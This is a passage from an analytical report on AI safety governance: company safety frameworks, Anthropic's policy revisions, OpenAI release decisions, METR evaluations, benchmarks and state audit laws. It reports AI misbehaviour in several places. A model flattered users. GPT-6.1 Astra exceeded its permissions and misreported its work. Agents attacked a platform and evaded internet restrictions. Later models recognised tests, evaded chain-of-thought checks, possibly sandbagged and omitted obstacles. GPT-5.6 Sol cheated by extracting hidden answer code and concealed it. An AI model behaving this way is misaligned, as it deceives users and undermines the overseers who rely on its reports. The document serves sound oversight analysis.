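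OpenAI and Google DeepMind also separate advice from decisions. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The framework has two levels, High, which requires safeguards before a model's release, and Critical, which also requires them during development. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Staff run early-warning tests to check whether a model is nearing one, and internal councils approve the response.

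*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave reasons and quotations for each of the 780 scores. Totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 policies would have scored 54 per cent.

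Stelling and colleagues found that the strongest part of the policies' provisions on decision-making was the protocols for reaching decisions, while ownership of risk was poorly defined. A company can therefore publish an orderly decision procedure without saying who is responsible for a particular risk. Most policies also left it unclear who could make the final decision or veto a release. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, although Anthropic scored 75 per cent.

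These scores are themselves a standardised measure, with familiar weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. They assessed whether a policy contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A company could therefore raise its score by adding promises to a document, much as law schools raised theirs by soliciting applications from people with little chance of admission. Anthropic scored highest, and two months later it loosened some of the promises that the scores covered.

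### Why Anthropic kept rewriting its policy

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company has revised it eight times since, and these were the main changes.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Staff argue that a model is far from a threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance |
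| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI research replace one, and a new weapons threshold is added |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | The company's own plans are separate from its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The threshold for automated research has a clearer definition |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons changes |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The threshold for automated research changes again |

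In the year before the 2024 revision, Anthropic struggled to keep to its own rules. It finished one round of tests three days late. In one field, its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required, because nobody knew how to predict a margin with confidence. The first policy also required a round of tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. This is a small but fairly direct case of goal displacement, since keeping to the schedule took effort away from finding out what the models could do. The account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in a looser schedule, but it is consistent with the company's decision to extend the interval to six months.

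Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed what the company could have to do when a model reaches a capability threshold. Under the earlier text, as it appears in a 2025 copy, Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. The new version lists what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its competitors do, and puts the more demanding measures in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

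Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stops to build safeguards while others continue, it loses the chance to do safety research on the best models, and the least careful companies set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

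GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It welcomed the new Risk Reports, but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and it worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, so people were mistaken to think it had bound itself irrevocably. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who says version 3 abandons a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk.

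The insider's defence is accurate, but it partly supports the critics' point. If a company can rewrite a threshold, outsiders have little assurance about what it will do when keeping to the threshold would hurt its business. Anthropic says that no careful developer had yet had to pause while others moved ahead, so it changed the rule before facing the hardest test. The old thresholds did lead the company to build safeguards and report its lapses, but they constrained it least where keeping to them would have hurt it most. The Army Corps of Engineers could not escape its benefit-cost test so easily, because Congress had written the test into law.

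### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to a purely numerical rule. It addresses the fear that AI could speed up AI research so much that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which it defines as twice the normal rate.

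Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together multiply a model's effective computing power by 9. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

For the doubling to count, progress must be twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best extended period before AI helped. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The first comparison requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without that help, and the last condition requires a forecast.

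The July revision addressed a case the earlier wording left open. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools keep it at the usual speed. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but Anthropic does not count this doubling, because a steady pace gives less reason to expect runaway progress. The argument is coherent, but the revision made the threshold harder to meet just as the company was getting close to it. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The two executives who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold also propose changes to the thresholds, although the board must approve any change.

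By the autumn there were several estimates of the speed-up. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's August report put it below 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including a private version of the report, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in that version. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the benchmark and productivity figures from METR's study, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives its overall figure.

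| What the estimate covers | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report | Below 2 | |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 | |
| Benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's overall estimate for October 2026 | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity | About 12 | |

The last row shows why the definition matters, since a threshold based on how productive staff feel would have been crossed long before. The other rows do not establish whether the true figure is above or below 2. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number.

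People who knew the evidence well still disagreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read her colleagues' study of the acceleration and thought the threshold had been crossed.

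On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing with the American securities regulator for its stock market listing, it said that it had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based the second on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

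Zinner explains that acting on a forecast has an advantage because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other developers how to go faster.

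Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. The company's plans for this stage include doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development work, and using AI to search the logs for threats. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

### Who gains from the judgement

Executives gain the most formal control. They interpret the policy, propose changes to it and decide whether the evidence is good enough. Evaluation teams also have influence, because they choose the tests and write the first draft, and a chief executive is unlikely to repeat their work. Similarly, the Bureau of Reclamation's analysts decided how to compare the plans for central Arizona, but a politician chose which one to adopt.

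The move from fixed tests to arguments probably weakened the evaluation teams in one respect. If a published rule blocks release at a score of 50 or higher, an evaluator who measures a score of 60 can make it embarrassing to go ahead. If the rule requires a strong argument, an executive can decide that the argument is strong enough. But an evaluator can now raise a danger that no test covers. Outsiders cannot tell which happens more often without fieldwork inside the company.

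The policy gives the people who build the models no special role in approving a Risk Report, although much of the evidence comes from them. METR relied partly on interviews with them and on informal polls. Until July, Anthropic had to show the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now has to show it to at least 200 employees, while staff with ordinary clearance see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. As a result, fewer employees can check the executives' decision against all the evidence.

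These policies do not fit well with the claim that a standard measure replaces deliberation. Anthropic began with tests fixed in advance, found them unreliable, and moved towards written arguments that colleagues and sometimes outsiders criticise. The number 2 in the research threshold also caused more disagreement than it resolved. But most of the people who could take part with full information were company employees.

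### When models do the rating

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company put the share at 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The figure soon appeared in Calvin's list of complaints.

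If Claude led 200 of 1,000 research tasks, and the rating model correctly counted 180 of these but wrongly added 80 of the other 800, it would report a share of 26 per cent instead of 20. The February figure is some reassurance, because a rater that wrongly credited Claude with one task in ten would have reported about 10 per cent even if Claude had led none. So if Anthropic used the same rater and method for both months, such mistakes must have been rare in February. They could still have become more common as the work grew more complicated and it became harder to tell who had led it.

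Researchers who can judge who led a piece of work have some of the same power as Crozier's maintenance workers, and they lose it when managers can get that judgement from a model. The staff who define "leads", write the model's instructions and check a sample of its answers by hand could gain influence, but the company needs only a few of them. If they stop checking, the company will depend on a measure that none of its staff can vouch for.

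Anthropic already uses its models elsewhere in safety work. The contents page of its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". In October the company met a goal of finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it used an automated system and assessed the result itself. The policy's recommendations for the industry call for very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, because those systems might be able to manipulate it.

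*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes how automating AI research could strengthen or weaken human oversight. AI systems leave detailed logs, which are easier to audit than human work, and automating routine tasks could give researchers more time for checking. But researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors, and a company with far fewer researchers could leave dangerous decisions to a few people. The paper proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time, how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions and how many errors got past human review. Anthropic's index measures how much work has passed to Claude, whereas these figures would help to show whether its staff can still catch Claude's mistakes.

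## Two release decisions at OpenAI

Anthropic's thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, but two release decisions at OpenAI depended more on how a model behaves. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after good test results and despite some testers' doubts, then withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own test results.

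### How the flattering update passed its tests

The GPT-4o update made the chatbot *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to how the company trains its models. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to a request, and the company rates them by several weighted *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely.

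The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. In the library example, staff moved their effort when the rewards changed. Training shifts a chatbot's behaviour in a similar way, but automatically, so the chatbot can become more flattering without anybody at the company wanting it to.

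OpenAI had tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. It then combined them and ran four kinds of check on the result. The last was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (run without users) | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
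| Expert hands-on testing | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported, but no test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Thumbs, preferences between answers, and usage | The small group of users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company also had tests for deception and made-up facts, which it used more to track progress than to stop a launch.

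Managers therefore had to weigh good figures against what the company called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". They chose to release the update because the users in the trial had liked it, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the update had a problem, and that night staff changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

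### Why a trial with real users missed the problem

The A/B test was not fully independent of the new training, because it counted thumbs-up ratings and the training had rewarded the model for earning them. A good result was therefore likely whether the answers had become more helpful or only more agreeable.

A trial can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 10,000 users try a new version, 6,000 prefer it, and it encourages dangerous delusions in ten. Those ten would hardly affect the average even if they complained, and they may well press thumbs-up, since the chatbot agrees with them. Some effects also appear only after a short trial has ended. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

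Return visits also played a part in the decision, according to a New York Times investigation of November 2025, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success. A version labelled "HH" internally did best in the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for the chatbot's tone, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it.

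OpenAI gives a milder account. It says staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but testers did not explicitly flag it during hands-on testing, and some were more worried about tone and style. In that case, managers overruled a vague unease, which is easier to excuse than overruling the correct diagnosis the newspaper reports. The two accounts could both be true if the team gave its warning outside the formal tests. OpenAI has an interest in the milder version, but in both accounts, managers gave more weight to favourable user data than to the doubts of experienced staff.

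The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was available for less than a week, so it is unlikely to account for all of these cases. According to The Decoder, the version OpenAI went back to also had problems with sycophancy.

Managers had to weigh the testers' doubts without knowing how the launch would go. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it has not said how often testers had doubts about the others. If they had felt uneasy about four of the five and only one went wrong, blocking a launch whenever they did would have stopped three harmless updates. The company says that this kind of testing involves taste. Managers could reasonably have wanted more than a feeling before they stopped a launch, but they could also have delayed it for a week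 and asked the testers to find out what was bothering them.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as formal grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release. These promises gave the testers' judgement a formal role it had lacked in April.

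As part of the remedy, OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. One possible test would show a model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the two verdicts. A bad result would have given the testers a number to weigh against the approval figures. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often lacked such a number when they argued with product managers. But if the company trained its models to do well on the test, a model could learn to judge business plans evenly and still flatter users about other work, such as poems.

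The episode is only indirect evidence about safety metrics, because the figures that managers relied on measured approval and return visits. The company had no safety metric for flattery in its release process, and one might have prevented the launch. The dispute also does not fit the claim that control passes to technically skilled members. The testers were experienced model designers, the people who ran the trials presumably had technical skills too, and managers decided between them. The episode gives more support to the claim about deliberation. The testers' doubts reached the managers but counted for less because they were not expressed as a score.

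### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision, in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said it also fell slightly short in how it told users what work it had done. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions, and it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or relied on outside tools when that was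 unsafe.

Jain said the model had improved in another respect, being less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Suppose a company gives a model 100 tasks, and 20 of them cannot be finished without exceeding the user's permission, for example by using a colleague's password. A model that respects its limits can finish at most 80, so a score for finished tasks would rank it below a model that ignores them and finishes all 100. The company therefore also needs to test whether a model stops when it should.

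OpenAI has tests of this kind. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two other models, includes "Obeying Restrictions" and "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". OpenAI also described an evaluation of the earlier GPT-6 Astra's alignment (how far a model acts as people intend) that could block even internal use of the model. It is not public whether the same tests produced the results that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers flagged problematic behaviour during testing, which could mean a failing score, a worrying pattern in records of the model's actions, or both.

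| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that prevailed | Users' approval and, by press accounts, return visits | Results on staying within permission and reporting work accurately |
| Who raised concerns | Expert testers, whose doubts did not block the launch | Researchers who tested the model |
| Who decided | Management, by press accounts | Not public |
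| Outcome | Released, then withdrawn | Not released |
| What outsiders know | The company's detailed account, and press reports | An executive's brief remarks, and press reports |

The second decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the first, which listed deception among the problems that could block a launch. But the company had other reasons for caution in September 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* lists several. Hundreds of the company's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer. Training of its most advanced models was on hold after an agent got round restrictions on internet access, although Mint reports that this involved a different model. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about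 to hold a hearing on rogue AI. Under that much scrutiny, OpenAI might have held back a doubtful model even without a formal test.

Holding the model back also put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic launched a competing model on the day the news came out, and OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin. OpenAI gave up a launch it had planned for the following month, so the test results, or the worries behind them, must have had some influence on the decision.

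A more important difference between the two cases may be what customers wanted. In 2025 many users liked the fault, at least at first, and it showed up as a success in the approval figures. Few businesses would want software that exceeds its permission and then gives a misleading account of what it did. The 2026 tests were therefore roughly in line with OpenAI's interest in keeping its customers, although a more persistent model also had some appeal. Neither decision shows what OpenAI would do if a model that users loved and that was ahead of its rivals failed a safety test.

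Test results apparently helped to stop a release in the second case, so the first case does not show that numbers always push a company towards release. The two cases also do not show that OpenAI had solved the problem in the meantime, because the company makes many release decisions and these two became public only because one went badly and the other was unusual.

### The model that came next

On 17 November 2026, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI had planned to keep the base of the shelved model and train it further for later versions. GPT-6.2 Astra may be one of those versions.

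In the new model's safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, it might tell a user that a program is finished without mentioning that one part never ran. This is close to Jain's second criticism of GPT-6.1 Astra. The shelved model may have been much worse in this respect, in which case OpenAI had good reason to treat the two differently. The company may also have accepted a weakness in November that it had found unacceptable in September.

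Outsiders could begin to settle the matter with GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and the pass mark, but Jain's remarks included neither. OpenAI is much more exact about performance. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

Even the full scores might be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading checks on its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. The commentator thezvi suspects that the model deliberately did badly on some tests of its biological abilities, or had some tendency to do so. This is a guess based on uneven results, and the outside experts who tested those abilities disagreed about whether the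 model had improved.

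## Common safety tests, outside evaluators and the law

Outsiders could use a common test to see whether OpenAI had lowered its safety standard between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and to compare rival companies' models. Every company would have to run the test in the same way, and an outsider would have to check the results. The closest existing equivalent is voluntary, and the first American state law to require outside audits lets each company set its own thresholds.

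### A common test for chatbots

MLCommons, a non-profit association that grew out of a project to compare the speed of AI computing, publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It tests how a chatbot answers requests in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, weapons, self-harm, defamation and unqualified legal or financial advice. MLCommons says the benchmark has more than 24,000 requests in each language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. AI models judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and people check a small share of the judgements.

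A chatbot's grade depends on how often its answers break the rules compared with a reference system's. The reference system might, for example, break them in 200 of its answers to 12,000 requests.

| Grade | Bad answers compared with the reference | Number in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 600 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 301 to 600 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 100 to 300 |
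| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many | 12 to 99 |
| Excellent | Under 0.1 per cent of all answers | Under 12 |

A chatbot with 90 bad answers gets a Very Good and one with 110 gets only a Good, although they hardly differ. If MLCommons switched to a safer reference system with 100 bad answers, the first chatbot would drop to Good without changing. Relative grades let the standard rise as the industry improves, but a buyer who sees "Good" learns only that the chatbot is about as safe as the reference system MLCommons chose.

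*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons wrote the test. A working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers. The contributors included staff of Google and Meta, which make chatbots, as well as academics, a Stanford mental health laboratory and an official from the European Commission's AI Office.

The main AILuminate test covers one request and one written answer at a time. It leaves out bias, which may appear only over a longer conversation. It also cannot show whether a model exceeds its permissions during a long task, which was the main worry about GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good in normal use, but every model tested did worse against *jailbreaks*, requests designed to get round its safeguards. MLCommons's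 separate jailbreak test was still a draft in mid-2026. It covered only models whose parameters anyone can download, and the published results did not name them.

No company has to use AILuminate, but customers could make it hard to avoid. In February 2026, MLCommons announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm (MLCommons, 2026). MLCommons plans to offer a simple risk label for non-specialists and a service that lets developers practise on the test while they adjust a model. If banks bought only chatbots with a good label, developers who wanted to sell to them would need one even if no law required it. Practising could help developers find real faults, but it could also teach them to fix only the kinds the test covers. MLCommons keeps half the test requests private so that developers can't memorise them, but developers can still prepare for similar requests.

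### One model, three scores

Outside evaluators can test abilities that AILuminate does not cover. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops and runs its own tests of advanced models, but it cannot regulate companies and relies on their cooperation. METR also writes its own tests. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

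In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves six honestly, fails four and cheats on ten. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success and 60 per cent if METR discards those attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol varied even more depending on how cheating was counted.

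| How METR scores cheating | Estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | What a decision-maker might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | The model is no great advance, so existing safeguards may be enough |
| Discards the attempts | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | The model might manage two days' work or five years' work, so the figure is little use |
| As success | Over 270 | Not given | The model is a huge advance, so release should wait for stronger safeguards |

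Estimates for GPT-5.6 ranged from roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.6 to nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Each method has something in its favour. An employer who wants a job done properly should count cheating as failure. Someone who fears that a model could escape control has a reason to give cheating some credit, because finding and exploiting a weakness in a test takes skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, though it may look neutral.

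METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also believed that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The specialists' judgement therefore mattered more than the measure, and they based it partly on evidence from the company they were evaluating. METR published all three estimates, which showed readers how much the result depended on the scoring, whereas a simple label would probably have included only one.

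METR's report also shows why a better score could be a cause for concern. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, but METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether the model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which they do not get in an ordinary test before release.

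OpenAI controlled METR's access. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight". An earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, carried the same notice about OpenAI's approval.

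In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators might be able to check whether a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour. But the pledges are voluntary, and evaluators who are given access may still not be free to publish what they find, as when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study.

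### What companies have to do by law

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, goes furthest towards making outside checks compulsory. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the third such state law, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

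To keep the auditor independent, the act bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company may forbid copying or note-taking. The company must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, with any redactions the act allows.

But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the act's requirements, which include following a safety framework that the company writes itself. Suppose two companies use the same test of dangerous ability, but one requires extra safeguards at a score of 50 and the other at 80. If both have a model that scores 70, only the first has to add safeguards, yet both could pass their audits. The audit could show that a company follows its framework, but not that the framework is good enough or that two companies'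 models are equally safe.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Even for a company with revenue of just over $500 million, a $3 million fine is only about 0.6 per cent of revenue. A critical audit report might cost the company more by alarming customers and investors.

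The act could still help a common test to spread, because each company's framework has to explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and agreed industry best practices. If most companies adopted AILuminate, for example, a company that didn't use it might have to explain why. The three state laws already have nearly identical definitions, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

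California added two laws in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. One covers how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 version of the registry bill covered only audits that another state law requires. If the final law keeps that limit, it regulates auditors but does not itself require any company to hire one.

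In the European Union, the AI Act places binding duties on companies that make general-purpose models. Companies can show that they meet those duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted. In the United States, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is not legally enforceable.

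| Arrangement | Status in autumn 2026 | Legal force | Who writes the test or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | In use, with the jailbreak test in draft by mid-year | None | An MLCommons working group |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing advanced models | Cannot regulate | The institute |
| METR | Testing models by agreement with companies | Private agreements only | METR |
| EU code of practice | In use | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties | Independent experts wrote the code, and companies choose many of the tests |
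| Illinois act | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Binding, with fines | Each company writes its own framework |
| California registry | Signed | Binding on auditors it covers | The state sets rules for auditors, not a test for models |
| White House accord | Signed by six companies | None | No common test |
| Pledges to host evaluators | Made by Anthropic and OpenAI | None | No common test |

### Would common standards make companies safer?

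A common standard would let outsiders check a company's claims. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes the Illinois act as part of a broader shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. If two companies took the same test under the same conditions, a journalist or customer could ask why one did worse. Executives would also find it harder to explain away a bad result if they had not chosen the test or the pass mark. Porter found with the Army engineers that a public rule limits the people who have to follow it.

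A standard that applied to every AI company would also weaken Anthropic's argument that it cannot commit to the most demanding safeguards on its own. A voluntary label or pledge would weaken that argument much less, because the least careful company could ignore it.

One objection is that a small group of specialists would end up defining safety. Few outsiders could have told METR how to score a model that cheats, yet the choice changed the estimate at least 24-fold. What a test should cover is also open to dispute. AILuminate covers hate and defamation, while the Illinois act concerns catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Neither covers flattery, the fault that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update. A company that met both standards could call its chatbot safe, and anyone worried about flattery would first have to argue that it was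 a safety problem.

Common tests may also draw attention away from what happens when people use a product. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare most current testing to a clinical trial and argue that AI also needs something like the monitoring that medicines receive after they go on sale. Such monitoring could show, for example, that staff spend hours checking a chatbot's answers even when they are correct. Schwartz and Waters are promoting their own testing forum, so they have an interest in finding fault with benchmarks. Their forum also plans to turn its observations into comparable indicators, and somebody will have to decide what those indicators leave out.

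If every company relied on the same test, they could all miss the same danger. The test might also go out of date quickly, as SWE-bench Verified did within 18 months. Bengio and colleagues write that governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence. Illinois avoided writing into law a test that might soon be useless, but as a result its audits will not produce comparable scores.

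### Do AI evaluations deserve to count as standards?

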